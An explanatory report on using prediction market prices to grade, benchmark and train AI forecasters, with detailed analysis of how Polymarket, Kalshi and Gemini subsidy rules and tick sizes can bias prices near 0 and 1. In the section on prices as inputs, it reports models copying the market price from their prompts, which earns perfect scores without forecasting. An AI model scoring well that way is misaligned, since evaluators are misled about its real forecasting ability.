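# Subsidized Prediction Market Prices as Training and Evaluation Signals for AI Forecasters

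## Prediction market prices and how AI forecasters use them

A prediction market is a marketplace where people trade contracts whose payoff depends on a future event, such as an election result or an interest-rate decision. The prices of these contracts serve as forecasts. In recent years, researchers have also used them to grade and train AI forecasters, which are language models that take a question about the future and return a probability. Prices are useful for this mainly because they are available before the outcome is known. For example, a contract on the 2028 US presidential election already has a price. On many markets, exchanges pay traders who post orders, or sponsors cover the losses of programs that quote prices automatically. If these subsidies shift a price, they also affect any score or training run that treats the price as the true probability.

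### Contracts, order books and the recorded price

Prediction markets usually trade binary contracts, which pay $1 if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. Dudík, Rogers and colleagues (2017), in *A Decomposition of Forecast Error in Prediction Markets*, give the standard reason for reading a contract's price as a probability. A trader who thinks the event has a 60% chance values the contract at 60 cents on average. If the price is 50 cents, that trader buys, which pushes the price up, while a trader who thinks the chance is 40% sells, which pushes it down. The price settles where buying and selling balance, and people read a price of 53 cents as a 53% chance. This works only if traders find it worthwhile to act on what they know. Someone certain that an event will happen may still decline to tie up 97 cents for two years to earn 3 cents.

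Contracts can be created at the time of a trade, without anyone issuing them in advance, as on Polymarket, a large exchange that settles trades on a blockchain. If one trader bids 60 cents for Yes and another bids 40 cents for No, the exchange converts their combined $1 into one Yes contract and one No contract, according to Polymarket's *Prices & Orderbook*.

Trading on such an exchange runs through an order book, the list of waiting offers to buy (bids) and to sell (asks) at stated prices. Polymarket's *Orderbook* has a small specimen:

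| Side | Price | Contracts on offer |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | $0.53 | 1,500 |
| Ask | $0.52 | 800 |
| Bid | $0.48 | 1,000 |
| Bid | $0.47 | 2,500 |

The spread is the gap between the highest bid and the lowest ask, which is 4 cents here. The midpoint is the average of those two prices, or 50 cents. The tick is the smallest step by which a quoted price can change. It is 1 cent here, so nobody can bid 48.5 cents. Polymarket changes the tick on a contract once its price rises above 96 cents or falls below 4.

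Suppose a trader now buys 1,000 contracts at once. The order takes the 800 on offer at 52 cents and 200 more at 53, for an average of 52.2 cents. The last trade is at 53 cents, while the midpoint has moved only to 50.5. A researcher who downloads "the price" could get either number. Polymarket displays the midpoint unless the spread is wider than 10 cents, in which case it displays the last trade. A trader who cancels a bid can therefore switch the display from the midpoint to the last trade, even if nobody has traded and there is no news.

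The buyer in this example is a taker, someone who accepts an order already in the book. The people who posted the waiting orders are makers.

Some markets don't need makers because they use an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price by formula and trades with anyone who accepts it. Purchases raise the quoted price and sales lower it. Manifold, a site where players bet mostly with play money, sets its prices this way, according to *Reasoning and Tools for Human-Level Forecasting* (2024). The standard formula is the logarithmic market scoring rule, or LMSR. It has one setting, the liquidity parameter b. Raising b increases both the size of the trade needed to move the price and the sponsor's maximum possible loss.

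### Why somebody pays for the trading

Posting orders is risky because a trader with newer information can fill them before the maker cancels. Suppose the maker in the table is offering 800 contracts at 52 cents when news raises the event's probability to 80%. The first trader to read the news buys all 800, and the maker loses $224 by selling contracts now worth 80 cents for 52. When takers have no such advantage, the maker earns about 2 cents a contract, the distance from the midpoint to the ask, and would have to trade 11,200 contracts with them to recover the loss.

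Market makers protect themselves by quoting far from the midpoint, quoting small amounts, or staying away. They mostly stay away from obscure questions, which leaves the order book close to empty. An exchange that wants a usable price has to compensate them for their expected losses. In its *Initial Market Maker Program Terms and Conditions*, filed in 2024, Kalshi, a federally regulated US exchange, lists the program's purpose as more liquidity (more orders to trade against), a tighter spread and more efficient pricing.

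The payments come in several kinds.

- A liquidity reward pays makers for keeping qualifying orders in the book, whether or not they trade. Polymarket's *Liquidity Rewards* and Kalshi's *Liquidity Incentive Program* both do this, each with its own formula for sharing out the money.
- A maker rebate pays a maker for each order that does trade, and under Polymarket's *Maker Rebates* the money comes from fees on takers.
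- A holding reward is interest on an open position. In March 2026 Polymarket offered 4% a year on selected long-running markets, including the 2028 presidential election, to keep long-term pricing accurate. Kalshi offered 3.5% on cash and open positions alike.
- The sponsor of an automated market maker pays by covering whatever the program loses to better-informed traders.

The rewards can be large and vary widely between events. A May 2026 version of Polymarket's *Liquidity Rewards* announced more than $5 million for sports and esports in April 2026. Each English Premier League match had $10,000 in total rewards, while a chess event had $100.

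### Scoring a probability

The Brier score and the log score can both be used to score forecasts from markets and language models. The Brier score is the squared error (f − o)², where f is the forecast and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The log score used here is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Lower is better on both, though *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) notes that the literature also contains the opposite convention, in which higher is better.

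Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating its true belief. Consider an event with a true probability of 80% and three possible forecasts:

| Forecast | Brier if it happens | Brier if not | Expected Brier | Log if it happens | Log if not | Expected log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.357 | 1.204 | 0.526 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.223 | 1.609 | 0.500 |
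| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.17 | 0.105 | 2.303 | 0.545 |

The honest forecast of 80% has the best expected score in both columns, even though a forecast of 90% would score better the 80% of the time that the event happens. The expected Brier score is p(1 − p) + (f − p)², where p is the true probability and f is the forecast. The forecaster controls only the second term, which is zero for a perfect forecast. The first term, 0.16 here, reflects the unpredictability of the event itself.

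Some sensible-looking scores lack this property. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (2021) gives absolute error as an example of an improper rule. An honest forecaster has an expected absolute error of 0.32 on the same 80% event, while one who exaggerates to 100% lowers it to 0.20.

Brier and log scores treat probabilities near 0% and 100% very differently, which is easier to see in log-odds. The log-odds of a probability p are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), which is 0 at 50%, about 2.2 at 90%, 4.6 at 99% and −4.6 at 1%. Going from 50% to 51% adds only 0.04, while going from 1% to 2% adds 0.70 because it doubles the stated chance. If the unlikely event happens, a forecaster who gave it 2% has a log score of 3.91 and one who gave it 1% has 4.61, but their Brier scores are nearly the same, at 0.960 and 0.980.

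A one-cent error in a price therefore matters little in the middle of the range but may be serious near 0 or 1, where people have also long suspected that market prices are wrong. The favorite–longshot bias is the pattern in which longshots (contracts priced near 0) are priced too high and favorites (contracts priced near 1) are priced too low. Contracts priced at 5 cents would show this bias if they paid off only 3 times in 100. With a binary contract, a Yes price of 5 cents implies a No price of 95 cents, so if the longshot is priced too high, the favorite is priced too low by the same amount.

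Dubach reports in *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* that quoted spreads on Polymarket are widest in markets trading below 10 cents, and compares this to the longshot bias at racetracks. The comparison is loose, because a wide spread makes the midpoint less reliable but does not by itself show whether it is too high or too low.

### Four ways a price reaches an AI forecaster

ForecastBench, a public benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, has put prices to three different uses. Half of its questions come from Polymarket, Manifold, Metaculus and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. (Metaculus collects forecasts and has no trading, so its "crowd forecast" is not a price at all.)

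One use of market prices is to grade forecasts on questions that have not yet resolved. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives a forecast on an open market question a provisional score, which is its squared distance from the platform's crowd forecast of the previous day. When the question resolves, the outcome replaces the crowd forecast. A forecast of 30% against a price of 40 cents starts with a score of 0.01, which becomes 0.49 if the event happens and 0.09 if it does not. Scores can stay provisional for a long time, since the market questions in one ForecastBench set have resolution dates as late as the end of 2050, according to *AIA Forecaster* (2025). Good Judgment, a firm that sells human forecasts, pointed out in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) that only a fraction of the benchmark's questions had resolved, mostly those with the shortest horizons.

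A price can also be the baseline to beat. The forecaster and the price are each scored against the outcome, and the result is the difference between their scores. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) describes how ForecastBench uses the market's Brier score to measure how hard a market question was. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous forum analysis with published methods, applied that comparison to 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions each. After correction for the number of tests, 442 did significantly worse than the market price and none did significantly better. The comparison slightly favors the market, because its price dates from the day forecasts were due, while the price in the forecasters' prompts was ten days older.

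The effect of a faulty price depends on whether the price is the grade or only the baseline. If a contract worth 2 cents trades at 4, a forecaster who correctly answers 2% loses points when the price is the grade, but on average outscores the price when it is only the baseline.

Researchers also use prices as a training target. In reinforcement learning, a model produces several answers to a question, receives a reward for each, and shifts toward the kinds of answers that earned higher rewards. In an Oxford thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, Levy (2025) rewarded small models for coming close to the current market price on Polymarket's 512 highest-volume yes/no questions. Rewarding a model for matching the market does little to make it more accurate than the market. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) makes this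 objection and recommends rewarding outcomes as well, with less weight on prices from markets with few participants.

Finally, a price can be an input to the forecaster. ForecastBench's tournament prompts include the market forecast, and some models copy it. Bastani and colleagues found a correlation of 0.994 between GPT-4.5's answers and the market values in its prompts, and the model submitted the exact market value on 26 of 122 questions. A model with web search may find the price on its own. The price can also reach a model without search. Levy reported in a note added in October 2026 that 8 of the 1,024 news summaries prepared for the models contained the Polymarket price or a figure close to it. If forecasts are graded against the same price the model has seen, the model can get a perfect score without forecasting by copying that price.

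### Outcome labels and price labels

Anyone who grades or trains a forecaster can compare its answers with an outcome label, which is the final 0 or 1, or with a price label, which is the market price at some moment.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) calls it the gold standard to run a forecaster on open questions and score it after they resolve. This takes time, and the outcomes are noisy. Levy illustrates the noise with a die. The right forecast for rolling a six is 1/6, but on any single roll a forecast of either 0 or 1 earns the best reward. Enough data can overcome this noise. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), who also describe outcomes as very noisy and delayed in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, used them to train a 14-billion-parameter model that matched or surpassed o1, a frontier model from OpenAI, in predictive accuracy.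 Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, also trained a model with a Brier-score reward, on more than 2,100 resolved Polymarket questions.

Outcome labels are unbiased, because events with a 2% chance happen 2% of the time on average, whatever their contracts cost. A price label is available immediately and can take a value such as 17 cents, while an outcome can only be 0 or 1. The price's average error determines whether it can stand in for the truth. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019) describes a 2017 result by Witkowski and colleagues that a proper score computed against a proxy still reflects accuracy as long as the proxy is unbiased.

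Suppose many unrelated questions each have a true chance of 2% and trade at 4 cents, so every price is 2 percentage points too high. Among 50 such questions, luck alone typically puts the share of events that happen about 2 points away from 2%, so the outcomes are about as far off as the prices. Among 1,000 questions, the typical gap falls to about 0.4 points, but the average price is still 4 cents. Using more questions also cancels out price errors that point in different directions, but not errors that repeat from market to market. A subsidy rule that covers thousands of markets could plausibly cause repeated errors.

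## How exchanges pay for resting orders, and who qualifies

A subsidy can push thousands of prices the same way only if it favors the same kinds of orders in all of those markets, so the eligibility rules matter. Exchanges publish these rules but change them often. In November 2026 alone, Gemini, a cryptocurrency exchange that also runs prediction markets, put an amended version of its *Liquidity Rewards Program* (2026) into effect, and Polymarket replaced the formulas in its *Maker Rebates Program*. A dataset with a year of prices probably spans several sets of rules.

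On August 12, 2026, staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees US exchanges such as Kalshi, issued an advisory on incentive programs for event contracts. Larsen, Molesworth and colleagues (2026), lawyers at Willkie Farr & Gallagher, summarize it in *CFTC Advisory on Incentive Programs for Prediction Markets*. The staff expect exchanges to show that they can prevent manipulation and price distortion, and they are wary of programs that guarantee market makers a profit or cover their losses. An exchange that materially changes its payments or eligibility rules must file again. The staff asked for amendments to existing programs by September 14.

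### Polymarket's liquidity rewards

Any maker on Polymarket can earn liquidity rewards without signing up. Each rewarded market has a daily pool of money, a minimum order size, and a maximum qualifying spread v, which is how far from the midpoint an order can be and still count. A specimen market in Polymarket's documentation has a pool of $100 a day, a minimum size of 100 contracts and a v of 3 cents. As of late November 2026, the calculation works like this:

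1. Once a minute, at a random moment, Polymarket samples the order book. A full day has 1,440 samples.
2. Each order that meets the minimum size and lies within v of the midpoint scores ((v − s)/v)² × size, where s is its distance from the midpoint. If v is 3 cents, an order 1 cent away scores 0.44 points per contract, an order 2 cents away scores 0.11, and an order 3 cents away scores nothing.
3. Polymarket adds up each maker's points in two totals. One covers bids for Yes and asks for No, which both pay off if the event happens. The other covers asks for Yes and bids for No.
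4. If the midpoint is between 10 and 90 cents, the maker's score is the smaller total or one-third of the larger total, whichever is higher. If the midpoint is below 10 or above 90 cents, the score is simply the smaller total.
5. Each maker's score, divided by the scores of all makers, gives that maker's share of the sample. The shares over the whole day determine how Polymarket divides the pool. It does not pay amounts below $1.

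If a maker quotes on only one side, the smaller of its two totals is zero. At a midpoint of 50 cents, it still gets a third of the points from the side it quotes, but at 5 cents it gets no points.

Polymarket adjusts the midpoint in step 2 for the minimum size, presumably so that a tiny order cannot shift the point from which it measures every order's distance. An in-game multiplier can scale the order scores, but it doesn't change makers' shares of the rewards if it is the same for every maker. Once a sports event has started, takers' orders are held for a short time before they can trade, and a maker's order has to rest for the same time before it counts toward rewards. Otherwise a maker could earn rewards on an order that no taker had time to accept.

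Suppose three makers quote in the specimen market and all their orders are 1 cent from the midpoint. The table gives their scores and daily pay if the book stays the same all day, first with the midpoint at 50 cents and then at 3 cents.

| Maker | Contracts bid | Contracts offered | Score at 50 cents | Pay at 50 cents | Score at 3 cents | Pay at 3 cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 200 | 200 | 88.9 | $46.15 | 88.9 | $66.67 |
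| Lopsided | 100 | 400 | 59.3 | $30.77 | 44.4 | $33.33 |
| One-sided | 0 | 300 | 44.4 | $23.08 | 0 | $0 |

The lopsided maker has 44.4 points on one side and 177.8 on the other. At 50 cents, a third of the larger total is 59.3, which beats the smaller total. At 3 cents only the smaller total counts. (Polymarket's own worked example places two orders on the wrong side according to its formula. The figures here follow the formula.)

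The balanced maker ties up $196 whether the midpoint is 50 cents or 3 cents, but it earns more at 3 cents. At 50 cents, its bid at 49 cents and its ask at 51 cents tie up $98 each. At 3 cents, its bid at 2 cents ties up $4 and its ask at 4 cents ties up $192, because selling Yes at 4 cents amounts to buying No at 96 cents.

The $23 that the one-sided maker loses goes to the other two, because the formula divides the whole pool among the makers who qualified, even if they were few and posted little. Taken literally, it would pay the full $100 to the only maker who qualified, even if that maker did so in just one minute of the day. The two-sided rule near 0 and 1 therefore reduces the number of makers who get paid without reducing the total payout.

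At very low prices, the bid half of the two-sided requirement is also easy to meet. If the midpoint is 1 cent and v is 3 cents, any bid above zero is less than 1 cent from the midpoint and scores at least 0.44 points per contract. Such a bid for 1,000 contracts costs less than $10, while an ask for 1,000 contracts at 2 cents ties up $980, so nearly all of the money at risk is in the ask. Near 99 cents, the bid for Yes is the expensive side instead.

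In March 2023, according to *An In-Depth Overview of Polymarket's Market Making Rewards Program* (2023), Polymarket counted only a maker's worse-scoring side, so one-sided orders earned nothing. By December 2025, it had the present formula, including the range from 10 to 90 cents, and described its method as essentially a copy of one used by dYdX, a cryptocurrency derivatives exchange. At that time it added up scores over 10,080 samples, the number of minutes in a week, instead of over a day as it does now.

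The reward pools change more often than the formula. In August, Polymarket added up to $1 million for crypto markets lasting between five minutes and four hours, including $300,000 for five-minute bitcoin markets. That program has since ended. Some markets also have sponsored rewards, which Polymarket reports separately from its "native" ones.

### Kalshi's liquidity program

Kalshi's Liquidity Incentive Program is open to most regular US members, but not to Kalshi's affiliates, users outside the US, or the customers of brokers. It is scheduled to end on January 1, 2027. Kalshi takes one snapshot of the order book each second, at a random moment.

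Each rewarded market has a Target Size of more than 100 and fewer than 20,000 contracts, and a Discount Factor of at most 1. A snapshot counts only if all makers' resting orders together reach the Target Size on both the Yes and the No side. An offer to sell Yes at 4 cents counts on the No side as a bid of 96 cents.

Kalshi measures an order's distance from a Reference Price instead of the midpoint. To find the Reference Price on the Yes side, Kalshi starts at the highest bid and moves down, adding up orders until they reach a fifth of the Target Size. Orders at that price or better score their full size. For orders below it, Kalshi multiplies the score by the Discount Factor once for each tick.

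Take a Target Size of 1,000 contracts, a Discount Factor of 0.5 and these bids for Yes:

| Bid | Contracts | Multiplier | Points | Share of the side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.48 | 50 | 1 | 50 | 6.9% |
| $0.47 | 400 | 1 | 400 | 55.2% |
| $0.46 | 550 | 0.5 | 275 | 37.9% |

The Reference Price is 47 cents, because the 50 contracts at 48 cents fall short of the required 200. This rule keeps a small order at the top of the book from increasing the measured distance of everyone else's orders. Another bid at 45 cents would earn nothing, because the higher bids already reach the Target Size. With a Discount Factor of 1, distance from the Reference Price would not affect the rewards for qualifying orders.

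Each snapshot's reward is split equally between the Yes side and the No side, so a maker who bids only for Yes can earn up to half of it, as long as other people fill the No side. Polymarket requires each maker to quote both sides when the price is near 0 or 1, while Kalshi only requires the book as a whole to have both.

Kalshi's published rules for this program set no price band. The three bids above would earn the same shares at 3, 2 and 1 cents, but they would tie up $15 in total instead of $465. The matching bids for No, at 95, 94 and 93 cents, would tie up $935 and earn the other half of the reward. Per dollar tied up, the Yes bids would earn about 62 times as much as the No bids. But nobody gets paid for a snapshot unless the No side also attracts orders.

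Kalshi also reduces the payout in proportion to the share of snapshots without enough orders on both sides. In its example, a market has a $100 reward and 8,000 of its 10,000 snapshots have enough orders, so a maker with 20% of the total score earns $16 instead of $20. If the price nears 0 and nobody bids 97 cents for No, the reward goes unpaid, whereas Polymarket's formula would still pay the whole pool to whoever qualified at some point in the day. Rewards on Kalshi range from $1 to $1,000 per market per day.

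Researchers can find out which order books had this subsidy. According to Kalshi's *Liquidity and Volume Incentive Programs*, each eligible market displays its pool, dates, Target Size and Discount Factor, and the same information is available through a public data interface. Polymarket and Gemini publish their settings too. Because these settings change, saving them with each price is the safest way to know which rules applied to it.

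Kalshi discloses less about some of its other arrangements. Under its *Liquidity Provider Program*, members who have signed a market maker agreement can bid in an auction by stating the smallest payment they would accept for meeting set requirements in a series of markets. In June 2026 Kalshi listed nine arrangements, each with one or two providers, covering subjects such as hourly New York weather, gas prices and Truth Social. The public list omits the payments and the requirements, so readers cannot tell from it whether these makers must keep quoting when a price approaches 0 or 1.

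### Gemini's liquidity rewards

Gemini pays only for two-sided quotes, whatever the price. Under the terms in force since November 10, 2026, a maker needs a bid and an ask of at least 100 contracts each, no more than 10 cents apart. Gemini checks the book at the same point in each minute. An order's score is its size divided by its distance from the midpoint raised to a power, which Gemini sets between 1 and 3 for each market. The rules also set a minimum distance, because an order at the midpoint would otherwise have an infinite score.

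In an example from the terms, the best bid is 49 cents, the best ask is 52, and the power is 2. One maker quotes 48 and 52 cents, another quotes 47 and 54, and each posts 100 contracts a side. The first gets about 79% of the snapshot's reward and the second 21%. A maker quoting 40 and 60 cents gets nothing because its quotes are too far apart. A maker who posts only a bid, at 49 cents, gets nothing either, even though that is the best bid in the book.

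Gemini's terms state that there is no price band, and they describe the risk of quoting near the top of the range. If a contract's midpoint is 98 cents, a maker who bids 97 cents for 100 contracts risks $97 to gain at most $3. To earn the reward, a maker has to accept that risk and share a fixed pool with everyone else who accepts it. Pools range from $10 to $10,000 a day. If no maker qualifies at a snapshot, Gemini keeps that snapshot's share of the pool.

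Both sides are compulsory, but they do not have to be balanced. Gemini adds the scores of a maker's bids and asks, while Polymarket near 0 and 1 takes the smaller of the two. For example, on a contract with a midpoint of 3 cents and a power of 2, a maker could bid 2 cents for 10,000 contracts, which costs $200, and offer 100 contracts at 11 cents, which ties up $89. The quotes qualify because they are 9 cents apart, and the bid earns more than 99.9% of the maker's score. On Polymarket with a v of 3 cents, the same orders would earn nothing, because the ask is 8 cents from the midpoint.

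Fixed snapshot times might also tempt makers to post orders just for the moment of the check. Under its terms, Gemini can withhold rewards for quotes posted without a genuine intention to trade. The terms also state that rewards are no guarantee against loss and that scores depend only on published criteria and the recorded book. These clauses may well be a response to the CFTC staff's August advisory, which discussed both guarantees and objective eligibility criteria.

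### Maker rebates and the fees that fund them

Liquidity rewards come out of a budget that the exchange sets in advance. Maker rebates usually come out of the fees that takers pay, so they follow the fee formula. Polymarket's present formula for the fee is

fee = contracts × fee rate × p × (1 − p),

where p is the price in dollars. After the changes of November 20, 2026, Polymarket has a fee rate of 0.05 for elections, sports, finance and technology, and 0.01 for economics, weather, culture and the rest of politics. Most crypto markets are also at 0.01. Geopolitics markets have no fee, and therefore no maker rebate.

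The fee curve used to be much steeper. In January 2026, when Polymarket charged fees only on 15-minute crypto markets, the fee peaked at 1.56% of the trade's value at 50 cents and fell to almost zero at 1 and 99 cents. The published percentages match the formula 0.25 × (p(1 − p))². The table compares the fees on 100 contracts under that schedule and under the present 0.05 rate.

| Price | January 2026 fee | As a share of trade value | Present fee at the 0.05 rate | As a share of trade value |
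|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.01 | $0.00 | 0.00% | $0.05 | 4.95% |
| $0.05 | $0.003 | 0.06% | $0.24 | 4.75% |
| $0.10 | $0.02 | 0.20% | $0.45 | 4.50% |
| $0.50 | $0.78 | 1.56% | $1.25 | 2.50% |
| $0.90 | $0.18 | 0.20% | $0.45 | 0.50% |
| $0.95 | $0.05 | 0.06% | $0.24 | 0.25% |
| $0.99 | $0.00 | 0.00% | $0.05 | 0.05% |

In January, the fee on a 50-cent contract was nearly 280 times the fee on a 5-cent contract. Today it is about 5 times as large. The fee per contract still shrinks as the price approaches 0 or 100 cents, but as a share of the contract's price, it is highest for longshots. A buyer pays a fee of almost 5% on a 1-cent contract and 0.05% on a 99-cent contract.

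Polymarket has changed the share of fees that goes to makers several times. In January it was 100% for the first three days, then 20%. Until November 20, Polymarket set aside 15% of fees for makers in sports, 20% in crypto and 25% in most other categories, and divided this within each market in proportion to the fees each maker's orders generated. Even a small maker could be paid if its share reached the $1 minimum.

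Under Polymarket's current rules, a maker's rebate percentage depends on its trading over the previous 30 days. The standard rebates start at $200,000 of volume, as weighted by Polymarket, and a Tier 4 maker gets 15% of the fees its own orders generate. Temporary campaigns can replace the standard rates.

A maker who sold 100 contracts at 50 cents in an election market used to earn a rebate of 25 cents, or 25% of a $1 fee. A Tier 4 maker now earns about 19 cents on the same sale, or 15% of a $1.25 fee. In other politics markets, where the fee rate has dropped from 0.04 to 0.01, the same maker's rebate has gone from 25 cents to about 4 cents.

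The rebates become tiny when prices are near 0 or 1. At a price of 2 cents, a Tier 4 maker in an election market earns about 1.5 cents for every 100 contracts that trade. To collect $100 in rebates, the maker would have to trade about 53,000 contracts at 50 cents, but about 680,000 at 2 cents. A liquidity reward, however, can be $100 a day at either price, and a maker can earn it without trading.

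Gemini's *Maker Rebate Program* uses the same p × (1 − p) curve but pays only for trades priced from 20 to 80 cents. Under the June 2026 version, assuming a taker rate of 0.07 and the standard 30% share, a maker received $0.52 per 100 contracts at 50 cents, $0.33 at 20 cents, and nothing at 19 cents. Gemini also charged makers a fee, which reduced the net gain in these examples to $0.08 at 50 cents and $0.05 at 20 cents.

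Polymarket US, an exchange with its own rules and fees, gave makers a small rebate that was largest per contract for favorites, instead of shrinking at both high and low prices. Its April 2026 *Trading Fee Schedule* set the rebate at 0.10% of the price paid, so 100 contracts earned 0.1 cents at a price of 1 cent, 5 cents at 50 cents, and 9.9 cents at 99 cents.

Takers can get money back as well. Polymarket's *Taker Rebate Program*, which began in May 2026, returned between 3% and 50% of a taker's fees, depending on the taker's recent weighted volume. Under the rules before the November changes, each purchase added the dollars spent × (1 − price) × a category weight to that volume. In crypto, spending $50 at a price of 5 cents added 109.25, while spending it at 50 cents added 57.50. Longshots therefore earned more credit per dollar but less per contract, since $50 buys 1,000 contracts at 5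 cents and 100 at 50 cents.

### Kalshi's volume program and its price band

Kalshi has also paid people simply for trading. Its Volume Incentive Program divided a pool among traders in proportion to the number of contracts they traded, up to half a cent per contract. According to a Kalshi page, only trades between 3 and 97 cents counted, "non-inclusive", which would exclude trades at exactly 3 or 97 cents. But the same page lists only prices below 3 and above 97 cents as ineligible, so it is not entirely clear whether trades at those two prices counted. The program's listed term ran from September 15, 2025 to September 1, 2026.

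Kalshi used this price band before the program began. In early 2024, it offered weekly rebates of 0.625% to 1.4% of a member's dollar volume, counting only trades priced between 3 and 97 cents.

Kalshi's *Volume and Liquidity Incentive Program* (2025) says the half-cent cap is meant to "help avoid price distortion" from the volume payments. The filing's band has a similar effect, whether or not Kalshi intended it. Half a cent is 1% of the price of a 50-cent contract, but it would be half the price of a 1-cent contract. Without a band, two cooperating traders could trade low-priced contracts back and forth and collect payments that were large relative to the money involved. The CFTC staff advisory recommends that exchanges look for prearranged trades and for wash trading, in which the same people are effectively on both sides of a trade.

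Kalshi's liquidity program, which pays for resting orders, has no such price band in its published rules. A contract at 2 cents could therefore be ineligible for volume payments while resting orders on it earned rewards.

### What the programs pay near 0 and 1

The table compares payments at 50 cents with payments at 2 or 98 cents. It shows rebates and volume payments per 100 contracts traded. Liquidity rewards do not depend on trades, so the table gives the conditions for receiving a share of the pool. The Polymarket rebates are for a Tier 4 maker.

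| Program and date of rules | At 50 cents | At 2 or 98 cents |
|---|---|---|
| Polymarket liquidity rewards, November 2026 | Share of the pool; one-sided orders score one-third | Share of the pool; one-sided orders score nothing |
| Kalshi liquidity program, November 2026 | Share of the pool; a maker may quote one side if the book has both | Same as at 50 cents |
| Gemini liquidity rewards, November 2026 | Share of the pool; each maker must quote both sides | Same as at 50 cents |
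| Polymarket maker rebate at the 0.05 fee rate, November 2026 | $0.19 | $0.015 |
| Polymarket maker rebate at the 0.01 fee rate, November 2026 | $0.04 | $0.003 |
| Gemini maker rebate, June 2026 | $0.52 | Nothing |
| Polymarket US maker rebate, April 2026 | $0.05 | $0.002 at 2 cents; $0.098 at 98 cents |
| Kalshi volume program, listed to September 2026 | Up to $0.50 | Nothing |

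## How payments and price steps shift an order-book price

A reward can change a recorded price only by changing the orders that traders post. Calculating the worst price a maker would accept helps show when this happens.

### A maker's break-even quote

Suppose a maker thinks a contract is worth 50 cents. It bids below that and asks above it, and the gap on each side has to cover its costs. The maker breaks even when

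half-spread = expected loss to informed traders + inventory cost − reward per contract traded.

The half-spread is the distance from the contract's value to the maker's quote. The expected loss is an average over all trades, including those with takers who know no more than the maker. Inventory cost is the cost of holding an unwanted position, including its risk and the money it ties up.

With an expected loss of 1.5 cents and an inventory cost of 0.5 cents, the maker bids 48 cents and asks 52. If the exchange starts paying 1 cent per contract traded on either side, the maker can bid 49 and ask 51, and competition from rivals with the same reward forces it to. The spread narrows from 4 cents to 2, and the midpoint stays at 50.

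If the exchange pays only for bids, the maker bids 49 but still asks 52, so the midpoint rises to 50.5. In general,

midpoint = value + ½ × (net cost of asks − net cost of bids),

where each side's net cost is its expected loss plus its inventory cost minus its reward. Equal payments cancel out. Anything that makes one side costlier or better paid than the other shifts the midpoint, even if every trader knows the true probability.

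Liquidity rewards do not depend on trades, so the reward per contract traded depends on trading volume. A $100 daily pool comes to 1 cent per contract if 10,000 contracts trade that day, and 20 cents if 500 do. For a thinly traded contract priced at 2 cents, the formula would then give a negative half-spread. Makers cannot quote that, because a bid above the ask would trade at once, so they compete for the pool by posting more contracts near the midpoint.

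### Evidence from stock exchanges

Stock exchanges have paid makers since the late 1990s, usually with money from takers. On NYSE Arca in February 2011, a taker paid 30 cents per 100 shares, of which the maker received 21 cents and the exchange kept 9, according to Foucault's *Pricing Liquidity in Electronic Markets*.

*Trading Fees and Efficiency in Limit Order Markets* (Colliard and Foucault, 2012) models how such fees affect trading. In a market without frictions, only the net fee, the part the exchange keeps, matters. Suppose makers quote 48 and 52 cents, and the exchange then charges takers 1 cent and gives all of it to makers. Makers can now afford to quote 49 and 51. A buyer pays 51 cents plus the 1-cent fee, for the same total of 52, and a seller still receives 48 after the fee. The quoted spread has halved, but everyone pays or receives the same amount as before.

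Malinova and Park (2015), in *Subsidizing Liquidity*, tested this idea using a fee change at the Toronto Stock Exchange. From October 1, 2005, the exchange charged takers 40 Canadian cents per 100 shares and paid makers 27.5 cents in stocks that also traded on Nasdaq or AMEX, two US exchanges. In other stocks, takers paid about 0.018% of the trade's value and makers received nothing.

One fee was based on the number of shares and the other on their value, so the exchange's net fees under the two systems were equal at a share price of $6.875. Malinova and Park focused on rebate stocks for which the two net fees were close, and compared the change in trading in those stocks with the change in stocks without the rebate. Any difference would then come from how the fee was split between makers and takers.

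At a share price of $6.875, takers in the rebate stocks paid 0.275 cents more per share than takers in the other stocks. If makers passed on the whole rebate, the quoted spread would fall by twice that, or 0.55 cents. *Subsidizing Liquidity* reports that quoted spreads fell while takers' trading costs, including the fee, stayed the same, which fits the net-fee argument.

Even so, traders accepted waiting orders more often, and each of these trades moved the midpoint less. Brolley and Malinova (2012) offer an explanation in *Maker-Taker Fees and Informed Trading in a Low-Latency Limit Order Market*. Many small investors pay their broker a flat commission, so they never see the taker fee on a particular trade, and a narrower quoted spread looks to them like a real saving. Traders on a prediction market who look at the quoted price and ignore the fee could react the same way.

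The net-fee argument also fails if the tick is too coarse for makers to adjust their quotes, as it usually is near 0 on Polymarket. A Tier 4 maker selling at 2 cents in an election market earns a rebate of about 0.015 cents per contract, while even a tick of a tenth of a cent is nearly seven times as large. A maker already close to improving its quote might do so, but most would keep the rebate. Liquidity rewards can be much larger per trade, so they are the more likely cause of any distortion near 0 and 1.

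Results from other stock exchanges are mixed. *Subsidizing Liquidity* cites two studies that found no effect on quoted spreads, though the exchange's total fee had probably also changed in both cases. UNSW BusinessThink's *Stock exchange rebates* describes an experiment in which even small fee changes shifted where people traded and how quickly makers' orders filled. Stocks have no final payoff of 0 or 1, so this research cannot show whether a subsidy moved the midpoint away from the right price.

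### The lowest midpoint a book can have

With a one-cent tick, the lowest possible bid is 1 cent and the lowest ask above it is 2 cents. A book with both bids and asks therefore has a midpoint of at least 1.5 cents, however unlikely the event. The highest possible midpoint is likewise 98.5 cents.

If the true probability is 0.3%, a midpoint of 1.5 cents is five times too high. In log-odds the error is 1.62, as large as mistaking a 50% chance for one of about 83%. With a tick of a tenth of a cent, the lowest midpoint would be 0.15 cents, so the midpoint could get much closer to the true probability.

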